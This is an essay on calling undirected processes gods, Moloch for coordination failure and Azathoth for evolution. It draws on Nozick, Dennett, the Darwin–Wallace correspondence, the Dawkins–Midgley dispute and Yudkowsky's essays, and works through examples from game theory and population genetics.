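# Moloch, Azathoth and other gods used to personify coordination failure and evolution

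## How a process nobody directs can look like someone's plan

Writers on rationality and AI safety have borrowed the names of two gods, Moloch and Azathoth, for processes that nobody directs. Moloch stands for competition that leaves every competitor worse off, and Azathoth for evolution. The writers meant the names to emphasize that terrible or intricate results can come about without anyone planning them. Critics reply that a god is an odd choice, since a god has a will and is easy to see as an enemy. An older question underlies the dispute, about how an outcome that nobody intended can look like a plan and when it makes sense to talk about it as one.

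People readily mistake the result of an undirected process for someone's plan. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, quoted at the start of Liberty Fund's *"Invisible Hand" Explanations of Society*, thought that people who see things in good order "instinctively assume that someone has intentionally placed them in that way". The usual corrective is what the philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (1994), calls an invisible-hand explanation. It shows how a pattern that seems to require conscious design can arise from the actions of agents who had no such pattern in mind. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, in which neighbourhoods separate although no resident aims to separate them.

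Nozick describes two kinds of process that work this way. In an equilibrium process, each part adjusts to its surroundings, which changes the surroundings of its neighbours, and together the adjustments make a pattern. In a filtering process, something removes whatever does not fit. According to Curren's *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had drawn a similar distinction in 1978 between "aggregate" and "functional-evolutionary" explanations. Coordination failure is an equilibrium process, and natural selection is a filtering process.

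### Two robbers and some beetles

A coordination failure is an outcome that all participants would trade for another, and which they reach because none can change it alone. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version given in *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a page on the rationalist forum LessWrong, two bank robbers sit in separate cells and each faces a year in prison. Each may betray the other. A robber who does so takes a year off his own sentence and adds two years to his partner's. His own sentence then depends on both choices:

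| | Partner stays silent | Partner betrays |
|---|---|---|
| He stays silent | 1 year | 3 years |
| He betrays | 0 years | 2 years |

Each robber serves a year less if he betrays his partner, whatever the partner does. So both betray and serve two years each, when they would have served one each if both had stayed silent. Neither can fix this alone, because a robber who switches to silence while his partner still betrays him serves three years instead of two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation payoff for betraying a silent partner, R is the reward for joint silence, P is the punishment for joint betrayal, and S is the sucker's payoff for staying silent alone. The size of the gaps doesn't matter. Under this ordering, joint betrayal is the game's only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the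 only outcome in which each player would do worse by changing just his own choice.

The robbers serve a total of two years if both stay silent, three if one betrays the other, and four if both betray. Someone who saw only these totals might guess that a person trying to maximise prison time had arranged the result, when each robber was trying to shorten his own sentence.

In the usual telling of the prisoner's dilemma, somebody did arrange the outcome. A prosecutor makes the offers, and joint betrayal gets him two convictions. Nozick allows that people inside an institution may not see a pattern that is plain to whoever set up the incentives. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has another story with the same structure and no prosecutor. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each may keep their cap or hand it over. Suppose each values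 their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If both hand over their caps, each has 2. If both keep them, each has 1. If only one hands over a cap, that person has 0 and the other has 3. The payoffs rank in the same order as the prisoners', so both keep the cap they like less without anyone having designed that outcome.

Selection produces the look of design in a different way. Suppose that one beetle in a hundred is born brown and the rest green, that they live on brown soil, and that birds overlook enough of the brown ones for them to leave 2% more surviving offspring per generation than the green ones. The ratio of brown to green starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.02 each generation. After about 232 generations, the two colours are equally common. After 500, about 99.5% of the beetles are brown, and they match the ground as if someone had painted them. Optimization pressure is the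 steady tendency of a process, such as selection or competition, to favour whatever scores higher on some measure. Here the measure is the number of surviving offspring, and anything else about the beetles, such as their comfort, affects the result only so far as it affects that number.

### Looking for the culprit

Personification means speaking of a process or thing as if it were a person with aims. Villain framing means explaining a harm by an enemy who intends it. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. An electrician who says that lightning wants to reach the ground personifies lightning without accusing it of anything. Someone who blames high prices on a secret meeting of grocers is using villain framing without personification, because grocers are already people.

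Blaming a coordination failure on a villain gets the motive wrong. Neither robber wants joint betrayal, which each ranks third out of four outcomes. It also suggests the wrong remedy. Any other pair who ranked the outcomes the same way would get the same result, so punishing or replacing the people involved changes nothing. Changing the payoffs would help, as would some way for the two to make a binding agreement.

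Karl Popper made a broader version of this complaint, which Charles Pigden examines in *Popper Revisited Or What Is Wrong With Conspiracy Theories?*. Popper used the name "conspiracy theory of society" for the view that one explains a social phenomenon by finding the people who wanted it and plotted to bring it about. He thought this view was a secular descendant of the belief that scheming gods control events. He also held that if conspiracies ceased, "we would still be faced with fundamentally the same problems". On his account, powerful men replaced gods as the explanation for misfortune, and a writer who calls a coordination failure Moloch is using a god as the explanation again.

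Pigden accepts that the theory Popper attacks is false but objects that hardly anyone holds it, since nobody thinks that plots explain everything or that every plot succeeds. Even Homer's gods split into factions, and the outcome was not always what either side intended. History is also full of real conspiracies, and the falsehood of the grand theory is no reason to dismiss any particular one. This seems right, and it matters for gods like Moloch too, because whether anyone planned a harm has to be found out case by case. Some cases are mixed. Nozick sketches how a ruling class might form without anyone aiming at one, as rich families send their children to the same schools, the children marry each other, and firms recruit from the circle they know. Once such a class exists, its members may deliberately maintain it.

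### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett spent much of his career arguing that it is sometimes reasonable to speak of aims where there is no mind, even if villain framing is a mistake. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) starts with someone playing chess against a computer and trying to guess its next move. The player can do this in three ways.

From the physical stance, one predicts a chess computer's response from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice, so people mostly keep it for breakdowns ("it isn't plugged in"). From the design stance, one follows the program's instructions and assumes that every part does its job, whatever the machine is made of. The best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict in this way. From the intentional stance, one treats the machine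 as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and works out the best move for an agent that knows the position and wants to win. The same person can switch between stances, using the intentional stance to play against the machine and the physical stance to repair it.

Each step up saves work but adds an assumption. The design stance fails if the machine is broken, and the intentional stance also fails if the machine is badly designed. In return, the intentional stance cuts the many legal moves in a typical chess position down to perhaps half a dozen worth considering, as Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers*.

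The same essay describes the general procedure. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Treated this way, a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, believes that the room is colder, and so turns on the boiler. The physical stance gives the same prediction from the bending of a metal strip, and the design stance from the fact that thermostats exist to switch boilers on below a set temperature.

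Dennett raises the obvious objection that the recipe works for everything, using the lectern in front of him as an example. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. One predicts that it will not move, and it doesn't. He answers that the exercise adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew what the lectern was going to do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The approach is more useful for lightning. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking second-best paths, and on that basis explained how to protect a water pump by providing another path that is better and more obvious.

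The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a tighter condition for saying that something has wants. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers exactly those episodes, but "it wants food" does. For a thermostat, one mechanical explanation covers all the cases, so talk of wanting adds nothing. Bennett's condition is awkward for anyone who personifies coordination failure. Where arms races and overfishing both fit the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff ordering T > R > P > S covers them without mentioning an aim of the whole. Their lack of a common physical mechanism is therefore not enough to justify speaking of aims.

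AI safety writers have taken up Dennett's account. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a long summary for LessWrong readers, uses it to examine how far it makes sense to treat a system as an agent, rather than whether the system "is" one.

### What it means for a pattern to be real

Admirers of a figure like Moloch sometimes say that it "compresses" a complicated process. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) makes it possible to state that claim precisely.

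Dennett prints six frames of 900 dots each. A program made all six by the same rule: ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along each of ten rows, which gives five black bars. It then flipped some of the dots at random, more of them in some frames than in others. In one frame the bars are almost perfect, and in another the noise has erased them. Someone sending a frame can always list every dot, which takes 900 bits, or can send the rule plus a list of exceptions. The data contain a pattern, by Dennett's definition, if some description of them is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

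Information theory lets us calculate the saving. If a share *p* of the dots doesn't fit the rule, listing the exceptions takes at least about 900 × H(*p*) bits, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), plus a little for the rule itself. With 1% noise, the exceptions take about 73 bits. With 25%, they take about 730, which is still a saving. At 50%, they take 900, so the rule saves nothing.

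Knowing a rule without its exceptions can often be enough. Someone who knows only that the frame shows bars with 25% noise, and bets on the next dot using that rule, will win about three times in four. Dennett imagines two such bettors. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works much harder on each prediction. Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance. Jones replies that if it were an illusion he would be broke, and in fact both of them are getting rich. By contrast, people have made money by selling astrology's patterns, but no one has made money by betting on them.

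To illustrate patterns of belief and desire, he uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two lit neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. Mathematicians have shown that one could build a general-purpose computer out of such cells. A self-reproducing version would take around ten trillion of them, and a screen fine enough to show it would be three kilometres across. Such a computer could play chess. Up close, an observer would see only flickering cells, but one who guessed that they were playing chess could predict the future of the whole array by working out White's best move. The goal-directed pattern is there even though no cell has a goal and nothing in the rule refers to chess. An observer who refused to use that pattern would have to calculate the states of trillions of cells.

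A figure such as Moloch compresses a process if describing cases with it, including listing its errors, takes less space than describing each case separately, and if bets based on it beat chance. A name alone does not do this. Dennett points out in a footnote that calling the six frames A to F only seems to shorten their description, because the code has to work for any possible frame, so each name would again need 900 bits. "Moloch did it" has the same defect if people say it of every misfortune. Any compression comes from a rule attached to the name, one that fits some situations and excludes others.

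### What the stance does not license

Being able to predict a thing by treating it as if it had aims doesn't justify the other beliefs people usually hold about someone with aims. We can predict a thermostat as if it were trying to warm the room, but this is no evidence that it feels the cold. Dennett made this point from the start, noting that people treat chess computers as intentional systems whatever they think about whether machines are conscious or count as moral agents. He calls ascribing beliefs and desires to imagined creatures on a distant planet "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", because the observer attributes only rationality, perception and action to them, and no human hopes, pleasures or outlooks.

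Malice is an additional hypothesis, and it leads to different predictions. A malicious robber would betray his partner even if doing so added a year to his own sentence, while the robbers in the prisoner's dilemma would stay silent as soon as silence shortened their sentences.

Purposeful-looking behaviour does not imply foresight. A chess program searches ahead, but selection produces similar-looking behaviour without doing so. Nozick suggests that evolution may have given animals an inborn preference for immediate rewards over later ones, which has roughly the same effect as calculating that they might die before a later reward arrives. Humans can also make this calculation, and if they apply it on top of the inborn preference, they discount the future twice for the same risk. A designer with foresight would presumably have avoided that.

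An argument can persuade only something that can understand it and change course in response. Dennett imagines fitting a thermostat with an ear so that people could tell it how cold they were, but ordinary thermostats have only one sensor and can't be persuaded. The robbers can be, but persuading just one of them gets him three years. Nobody can appeal to their joint outcome, because it is not another party that could listen.

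### The charge of fiction

Critics have often told Dennett that all this amounts to a useful fiction. He had compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and the philosopher Peter Smith, whom Dennett quotes, objected that centres of gravity are handy falsehoods. The attraction between the Earth and the Moon does not involve two point masses, although for many calculations we can pretend that it does. If beliefs are like that, Dennett cannot also claim that the intentional stance picks out something real. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, calls him an instrumentalist, someone who values a theory as a tool for prediction without claiming that it is true. Stich finds support in Dennett's own earlier description of beliefs as "idealized fictions".

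Dennett replies that some abstract objects are more useful than others. He defines "Dennett's lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that can be drawn around all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity but useless. Centres of gravity are real in the sense that matters to science because they help to represent real forces, and beliefs are real in the same sense as long as ascribing them predicts what people do. Dennett had already argued that we are free to choose a stance, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact. Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics would still miss something if they failed to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. He called his position a mild realism and, as *Minds materials and metaphors* (2024) notes, rejected the label "fictionalist".

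The reply is persuasive about patterns but less so about gods, because a god has traits beyond the pattern it stands for. Even if Moloch does stand for a real regularity in how competitors behave, his appetite for sacrifice is still fictional. Dennett also concedes that two quite different interpretations of the same person might predict equally well over the long run and still differ on a crucial case, with no deeper fact to settle which is right. So even if one figure predicts well, another may predict just as well and imply a different course of action.

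### Three questions for any figure

It therefore makes sense to ask what any god or other personification lets readers predict that they couldn't before, what false belief it adds, and what it leads people to do.

The electrician's description of lightning is useful. It predicts where the current will go and leads people to install a better conductor. It also implies that lightning can be tricked, which is false but harmless. Dennett's essay opens with a less useful personification, from a tale by Somerset Maugham. A servant meets Death in the market at Baghdad, is frightened and rides off to Samarra, where Death had an appointment with him that night. Like the lectern example, this predicts little, since everyone knew that the servant would die some day. It also implies that the place and hour are fixed whatever he does, which is false, and a man who believed it would see no reason to step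 out of the way of a cart.

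## Darwin's "Natural Selection" and Dawkins's selfish gene

Biologists argued about personifying evolution for more than a century before rationalist writers took up the practice. Charles Darwin chose the term "natural selection" by analogy with selective breeding, in which people choose which pigeons, cattle and racehorses to breed. Before *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859, the botanist Asa Gray objected that Darwin was using the term "as an agent", according to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Natural Selection*. Darwin replied that he used it "much as a geologist does the word Denudation". He added that without some shorthand he would have to explain every time that slight variations useful to an individual tend to survive in the struggle for life and pass to its offspring.

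The complaints continued after publication. The physician Henry Holland wrote that different passages could lead a reader to take natural selection for a necessity, an accident, an instinct or an "intellectual volition". Darwin had some sympathy with this. He thought the term in the first French translation, *élection naturelle*, did imply deliberate choice, and he insisted on *sélection* in the next. He also qualified his 1859 statement that natural selection "is daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation in the world, adding the word "metaphorically" in 1860, as the side-by-side editions at Darwin Online show.

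The third edition (1861) has a paragraph defending the term, which Darwin Online also reproduces. Darwin reports the charge that he speaks of natural selection "as an active power or Deity", and asks who objects when an author describes "the attraction of gravity as ruling the movements of the planets". He points out that chemists speak of "elective affinities", though an acid doesn't elect the base it combines with. He grants that, taken literally, the term is "a misnomer" (from 1869, "a false term"), but he thinks such expressions are "almost necessary for brevity". He uses "Nature" to mean "only the aggregate action and product of many natural laws". He predicts that readers will forget these objections, which he considers superficial, with a little familiarity.

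Darwin's comparison with gravity is weaker than it looks. Leibniz had objected to attraction, accusing Newton of bringing occult qualities into philosophy, as Darwin himself mentions elsewhere in the same edition. Taking "selection" literally is also a worse mistake than taking "attraction" literally. It puts back the designer whom the theory had made unnecessary, while a reader who takes "attraction" literally has an odd picture of the planets but still gets their orbits right.

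### Wallace's cure

Five years later, Alfred Russel Wallace told Darwin in *From A. R. Wallace 2 July 1866* that intelligent people still failed to see that natural selection acts by itself. Wallace had discovered the principle independently and accepted it. His two recent examples were a reviewer, who had accused Darwin of something like blindness for not noticing that selection needs "the constant watching of an intelligent 'chooser'", and the French philosopher Paul Janet, who had said much the same.

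Wallace blamed the term "natural selection", the constant comparison with breeders, and Darwin's habit of personifying Nature as "preferring" or "seeking only the good of the species". (The editors of the letters point out that Darwin had not used those words in the *Origin*, though he had written of natural selection "favouring the good and rejecting the bad".) Wallace proposed replacing the term with "survival of the fittest", which the philosopher Herbert Spencer had introduced in 1864. He argued that Spencer's phrase stated the facts plainly, and that nobody could think survival required a chooser. He also considered the metaphor of selection inaccurate, because nature "does not so much select special variations, as exterminate the most unfavourable ones". He added that Darwin had been using "natural selection" in two senses, for the preservation of favourable variations and for the change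 this preservation produces.

He went through his own copy of the *Origin*, crossing out the old term and pencilling in the new one. But one of the sentences he offered as an improvement still has Nature acting "only for that of the being she tends", and he admitted that he was "very apt" to personify her himself.

In *To A. R. Wallace 5 July 1866*, Darwin agreed that Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" had advantages and promised to use it, but he would not give up "natural selection". Too many people at home and abroad had adopted the term, he still saw some value in its link with breeding, and he doubted that any wording would help some readers. His main complaint was that "survival of the fittest" could not serve as a noun governing a verb. Darwin wanted to keep using "natural selection" as the subject of verbs like "scrutinise" and "reject", which Wallace wanted to stop because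 it made natural selection sound like a person.

In the fifth edition (1869), Darwin used both terms and retitled the chapter "Natural selection or survival of the fittest". According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest*, readers took "fittest" to mean strongest or healthiest, and the theologian James Martineau took it to mean "better". Wallace was right that Spencer's phrase, his suggested substitute, didn't need a chooser, but it did need a standard of fitness, and readers supplied a moral one.

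### What Dawkins meant by "selfish"

A century later, the zoologist Richard Dawkins tried to explain why animals often help others to their own detriment. Biologists had tended to say that animals did this for the good of the species. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Dawkins argued that biologists should ask instead which genes the behaviour helps to survive.

Dawkins defined "altruistic" and "selfish" by effects, regardless of motive. Something is altruistic if it behaves so as to increase another such thing's chances of survival at the expense of its own, and selfish if it does the opposite. *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (Dawkins, 1981) gives the example of an oak tree, which would be altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so shaded nearby saplings less.

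The same article applies the idea to maternal care. Genes that make mothers look after their young tend to survive in the bodies of those young, while genes that make mothers neglect them tend to end up in dead infants. Over the generations the first kind becomes common, so genes that are selfish in the defined sense produce mothers who unselfishly care for their young.

In The Selfish Gene, Dawkins also allows himself to talk about genes "as if they had conscious aims", provided that he can always translate this back into respectable terms. The account of maternal care is a good translation of this kind. The dispute that followed was largely about passages that were harder to translate.

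### Midgley's attack and what survived of it

In *Gene-juggling* (1979), the philosopher Mary Midgley wrote that genes "cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous". She read Dawkins as an egoist, someone who believes that people act only from self-interest. She argued that because animals plainly do not behave that way, he had attributed the selfishness to genes instead, where nobody could check it, and then used it to explain human emotions.

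Dawkins easily won this part of the argument. He had defined "selfish", and Midgley had judged his sentences by a different definition. He also said that the facts of animal behaviour show individual selfishness is not a general rule, that he doubted human emotions were fundamentally selfish, and that he disapproved of egoism.

Dawkins won the argument about genetics too. Midgley objected that behaviour depends on many genes working together, so there can be no single gene for bearing grudges or saving a companion from drowning. Dawkins answered that a "gene for" something is always a gene that makes a difference to it, given all the other genes. He compared genes to a recipe. No crumb of a cake corresponds to any one word of the recipe, but if a hundred cakes follow one version and a hundred follow another with a single word changed, that word explains the consistent difference between the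 two batches. Midgley was right that genes depend on each other, but that doesn't mean selection can't favour one version of a gene over its rivals.

Her better argument was about metaphor. A scientific model, she wrote, is a metaphor that someone has "carefully pruned". Biologists who talk about mechanisms in the body have dropped the idea that a mechanism needs a maker, and they must not bring it back for effect. Anyone who calls genes selfish has to drop the idea of motive in the same way. Dawkins had not always done so. Near the start of the book he wrote: "Let us try to teach generosity and altruism, because we are born selfish." Nothing in his theory supports the claim that we are born selfish, since by his own account selfish genes can build a devoted mother.

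In his introduction to the thirtieth-anniversary edition of *The Selfish Gene* (2006), Dawkins conceded that "born selfish" was misleading and asked readers to mentally delete it.

In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, Midgley (1983) apologised for losing her temper but stood by her objections. She argued that a word's technical sense ought to be part of its normal meaning, and that "selfish" normally refers to motives. Dawkins had pointed out that physicists speak of particles with "charm". Midgley replied that nobody could read a statement about a particle's charm in the everyday sense, whereas many statements about selfish genes make familiar sense as claims about people. She thought it was not enough to give a new definition and repeat it now and then. In her view, a careful writer would have avoided emotive phrases such as "ruthless selfishness", which appears two pages before the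 definition, and would certainly have kept "selfish" out of the book's title.

Midgley also feared that calling people "survival machines" for their genes would encourage the kind of resignation shown by Edward Youmans, who popularised Spencer in the United States. Youmans once denounced the political corruption of New York, but when the economist Henry George asked what he was going to do about it, he said that he could do nothing because it was all a matter of evolution, and that things might improve in four or five thousand years. Dawkins had urged the opposite, telling readers to learn what their genes were "up to" so that they could "upset their designs". But he had also said that culture consists of "memes", units of imitation that are just as selfish as genes, and Midgley asked what part of a person was left to resist.

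This seems to me a fair hit on the rhetoric, though not on the theory.

 Someone who knows that a gene's "designs" are only its effects on how many copies survive has no reason for either despair or rebellion.

*The Selfish Gene* turned fifty in 2026, and the debate is now about whether it is outdated. The historian Nathaniel Comfort wrote in *Nature* that it was, and favoured an "extended" evolutionary theory over the one the book popularised. The biologist Jerry Coyne (2026) rejected this in *Nathaniel Comfort’s misguided take on The Selish Gene at 50*, and Hooper (2026), in *Cinquant’anni di egoismo*, also judged that the central thesis still holds.

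### Treating the organism as an agent, or selection itself

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha shows more precisely when such talk is safe by distinguishing two practices that biologists often confuse. One treats an evolved organism as if it were an agent pursuing a goal, as when a biologist asks why a bird would want to lay fewer eggs than it could. The other, which Darwin's critics were complaining about, treats natural selection itself as the agent, as when someone says that Mother Nature chose the smaller clutch.

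Okasha defends the first practice when an organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its evolved traits work together towards a single overall goal, usually survival and reproduction. A hawk's eyes, wings and talons, for example, all help it to catch food and so to leave offspring. Most organisms meet this condition most of the time because the genes in a body normally have the same chance of getting into each egg or sperm, so whatever helps the body to reproduce helps nearly all of them. Many organisms also adjust their behaviour to circumstances to serve the same goal, which makes the comparison with an agent closer.

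The second practice, treating selection as an agent, is much harder to justify. An agent needs a goal that it reliably pursues, and selection does not reliably raise the fitness of the population, which is the obvious candidate. Dawkins's own model of grooming birds shows this. "Suckers" groom every bird that needs it, "cheats" accept grooming and never return it, and "grudgers" groom any bird except those that have refused them before. Grudgers take over if they start above a critical frequency, and otherwise the cheats do. A Mother Nature who wanted birds free of parasites would always choose the grudgers, but the outcome of selection depends on the starting frequencies and can be a population of cheats with nobody to groom them.

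Azathoth, the name that the rationalist writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave to evolution, belongs to this second practice, although he made the god mindless.

### Hidden agendas and reasons without a reasoner

Peter Godfrey-Smith is more suspicious of such personification. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) he borrows the biologist Richard Francis's phrase "Darwinian paranoia" for the tendency to see hidden agendas everywhere in evolution. He suggests that people are especially attracted to stories in which a benevolent power arranges everything for the best, and to stories in which hidden agents, once demons and now selfish genes and memes, pursue plans that conflict with our own. He worries that these stories appeal to people whether or not they fit the facts, so a biologist who starts by asking what a gene wants may stop asking whether anything in the case resembles wanting.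 Midgley had earlier made a similar complaint, that a reader of Dawkins would come to see his feelings as "devices placed in him by alien beings in order to manipulate him".

Daniel Dennett, whose intentional stance allows talk of aims where it predicts behaviour, took the opposite side. He spoke freely of Mother Nature and argued that evolution produces reasons that no mind ever held, which he called free-floating rationales. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. The chick then gets all the food, which explains why the behaviour spread, but the chick doesn't know this reason and neither did anyone else when the behaviour evolved. Dennett thought that biologists who refuse to look for such reasons give up one of their best tools for finding out what a trait does.

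Dennett also argued from the fact that human minds are products of evolution. If there could be no reasons before there were minds to hold them, it is hard to explain how the first minds came to have any. He preferred to say that reasons came first and that creatures able to represent them appeared gradually.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor questioned what these reasons are. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. In a pond where all such things are flies, a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at dark specks eat equally well, so selection cannot favour one over the other, though a person choosing between the two designs could have had either in mind. Dennett accepted that there may be no fact about which one Mother Nature "meant". This did not trouble him much, because he believed that human meanings are indeterminate in the same way.

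One can keep most of what Dennett wanted to protect without invoking Mother Nature. The cuckoo chick's behaviour has a purpose in its own life, and a biologist can discover that purpose by treating the chick as an agent. Adding a second agent who gave the chick that purpose yields no further predictions and brings back the chooser whom Wallace tried to remove.

### How many chicks should a bird raise?

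Agent talk works best when it describes a parent's investment in its offspring. Suppose food is short, and each chick's chance of surviving falls as the brood grows. For an ordinary pair of birds with *n* chicks, let that chance be 1 − *n*/16. The expected number of survivors is then *n*(1 − *n*/16), which is highest at eight chicks. For a pair with a better territory, let the chance be 1 − *n*/20. The expected number of survivors is then highest at ten chicks.

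| Chicks in the nest | Survivors, ordinary pair | Survivors, pair with better territory |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.75 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 12 | 3 | 4.8 |

If we treat each pair of birds as an agent that wants as many surviving young as possible, then each pair has already chosen the best number of eggs for its own circumstances. Adding chicks to a nest or taking some away should therefore lower the number that survive. Someone who only counted nests would find that broods of ten produce five survivors and broods of eight produce four, and might conclude instead that the birds with eight chicks ought to lay more eggs.

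In a study published in 1988, Pettifor, Perrins and McCleery tested this on great tits in a wood near Oxford. They compared nests where researchers had added or removed chicks with nests left alone. On average, the parents did best with the number of eggs they had laid themselves. The birds didn't need to calculate this number, because selection had favoured those that matched their clutches to what they could feed. Asking what a sensible parent would do was a quick way to work out the result.

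### A mouse at odds with itself

The same method fails on house mice that carry the *t* haplotype, a block of linked genes that biases inheritance in its own favour. A male with one copy passes it to about 90% of his offspring instead of the expected half, because sperm carrying the block disable the sperm that lack it. With many versions of the haplotype, embryos that inherit two copies die.

While the block is rare, nearly every carrier mates with a non-carrier. Carrier males pass the block to 90% of their young and carrier females to 50%, for an average of 70%. If each mouse leaves two offspring, the number of carriers grows by a factor of 1.4 per generation. As carriers become common, they mate with each other more often, and 45% (0.9 × 0.5) of the embryos from these pairs inherit two copies and die.

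If the male mouse were an agent that wanted as many surviving descendants as possible, he would not disable half his own sperm to spread the *t* haplotype, which may kill nearly half his litter. This prediction is wrong because the mouse has no single purpose. The *t* haplotype gains from the biased transmission, while genes elsewhere in his body gain nothing from it and share in the losses, so selection favours any of them that suppress it.

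A biologist can still make some of the predictions by treating the haplotype as the agent instead. This explains why it spreads when rare and why other genes evolve to resist it. But an agent trying to copy itself would be unlikely to kill the embryos that carry two copies. Biologists usually attribute those deaths to harmful mutations trapped in the same block of genes, and treating the haplotype as an agent would not reveal those mutations.

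## Azathoth, or evolution as a blind and mindless god

Azathoth is a god in the stories of H. P. Lovecraft, an American horror writer of the 1920s and 1930s. He sits at the centre of the universe, blind and mindless. Lovecraft's gods are frightening mainly because they don't care about human beings, and Azathoth can't care because he has no mind.

Yudkowsky compared evolution to Azathoth in his November 2007 essay *An Alien God*. Azathoth appears only near the end. Most of the essay is about what we should expect to find in nature if evolution rather than a designer made it.

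### What a designer would have done differently

Yudkowsky starts with foxes, which look well designed for catching rabbits, and rabbits, which look well designed for escaping. But nobody designs a toaster oven with one part to bring electricity to the coils and another to keep it from them. If the animals were designed, many quarrelling gods would be a better guess than one. Yudkowsky wondered whether anyone had noticed this before, and a reader told him that David Hume had. Other readers objected that toasters do contain a switch to cut the current. Yudkowsky answered that the switch and the circuit are not in conflict, since the circuit doesn't try to bypass an open switch. His own explanation for the animals is that each breeding population evolves separately. Genes that help foxes catch rabbits become more common among foxes, genes that help rabbits escape become more common among rabbits,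 and nothing reconciles the two.

Yudkowsky worries that many people who have replaced "God did it" with "evolution did it" still imagine something that looks over nature and picks out good ideas. He calls this the Evolution Fairy and denies that it exists. The biologist George Williams had remarked that many non-biologists think rattlesnakes grow rattles for people's benefit. But a gene for rattles can spread only by leaving more copies of itself, not by helping people. Perhaps it does so because large animals avoid stepping on a snake they can hear. This restriction makes the theory informative. Yudkowsky writes that the theory would be worthless if it could explain a toaster oven as easily as a tree.

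Ichneumon wasps paralyse caterpillars so that their larvae can eat them alive, and Darwin could not believe that a good and all-powerful God had designed this. Yudkowsky points out that the wasp could also anaesthetise the caterpillar with almost no loss to its own reproduction. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out, and a painless death would not reduce their reproduction, since they will have no more young either way. These arguments would probably persuade a human opponent, but with evolution, Yudkowsky writes, "There's no one to argue with." A gene that gave old elephants a painless death would leave no extra copies of itself, so selection would not favour it.

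The backward retina shows evolution's lack of foresight. In the human eye, the light-sensitive cells are at the back and the nerves are in front of them, so the nerves pass back through the retina and leave a blind spot. An engineer could turn the cells round and reroute the nerves at the same time. A mutation that only turned the cells round would blind the animal, even if a second mutation that rerouted the nerves would then produce a better eye. One reader replied that the human arrangement may make vision more precise. Even if it does, selection can't favor a mutation for benefits that depend on a later one.

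Yudkowsky then compares evolution to a god. He thinks theologians who inferred a maker were closer to the truth than people who believed that mice arose from straw and dirty shirts, because selection, unlike mutation, isn't random. Evolution resembles God in having no body, operating everywhere in nature and being billions of years old. But it has no mind, works against itself, often designs badly and "isn't nice". He concludes that if it were a god, it would be Azathoth rather than Jehovah.

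The figure therefore corrects the mistake of expecting evolution to be kind, unified or far-sighted. People may go on imagining a maker after learning that there isn't one, and a stupid, indifferent maker misleads them less than a helpful one. The predictions, though, come from the rule about copies of genes, which Yudkowsky explains well before he mentions Azathoth. Someone who remembered only the god could not explain why rattles evolved and painless deaths did not.

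### Calculating how slow evolution is

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, written the same month, Yudkowsky puts numbers on the idiocy. Suppose that the bearers of a new mutation have 1 + *s* times as many children as everyone else, in a population of *N*. If the mutation spreads at all, the number of generations it needs to reach everyone is about

2 ln(*N*)/*s*

| Population | Advantage | Generations |
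|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3% | 768 |
| 500,000 | 3% | 875 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 2,763 |

The formula follows from the same kind of growth as in the brown beetle example. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at roughly 1 to *N* and ends at roughly *N* to 1, so it grows by a factor of about *N*². Since it grows by a factor of 1 + *s* each generation, this takes ln(*N*²)/ln(1 + *s*) generations, which is close to 2 ln(*N*)/*s* when *s* is small. With a 3% advantage, making the population five times larger adds only 107 generations, whereas halving the advantage doubles the time. The spread is especially slow at first. In a population of 100,000, only about 7% carry a mutation with a 3% advantage after 300 generations.

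Most beneficial mutations never spread to everyone, because a single copy can easily disappear by bad luck. A new mutation with a reproductive advantage of *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone, or 6% for an advantage of 3%. Suppose that a bearer leaves 1 + *s* children with the mutation on average, and that the actual number varies at random, following a Poisson distribution. With *s* = 0.03, the first bearer has a 36% chance of leaving none. Let *p* be the chance that the mutation survives indefinitely. It dies out only if the line of every child who inherits it dies out, so 1 − *p* = e^(−(1+*s*)*p*). When *s* is small, *p* is close to 2*s*. For *s* = 0.03, the equation gives 5.8%.

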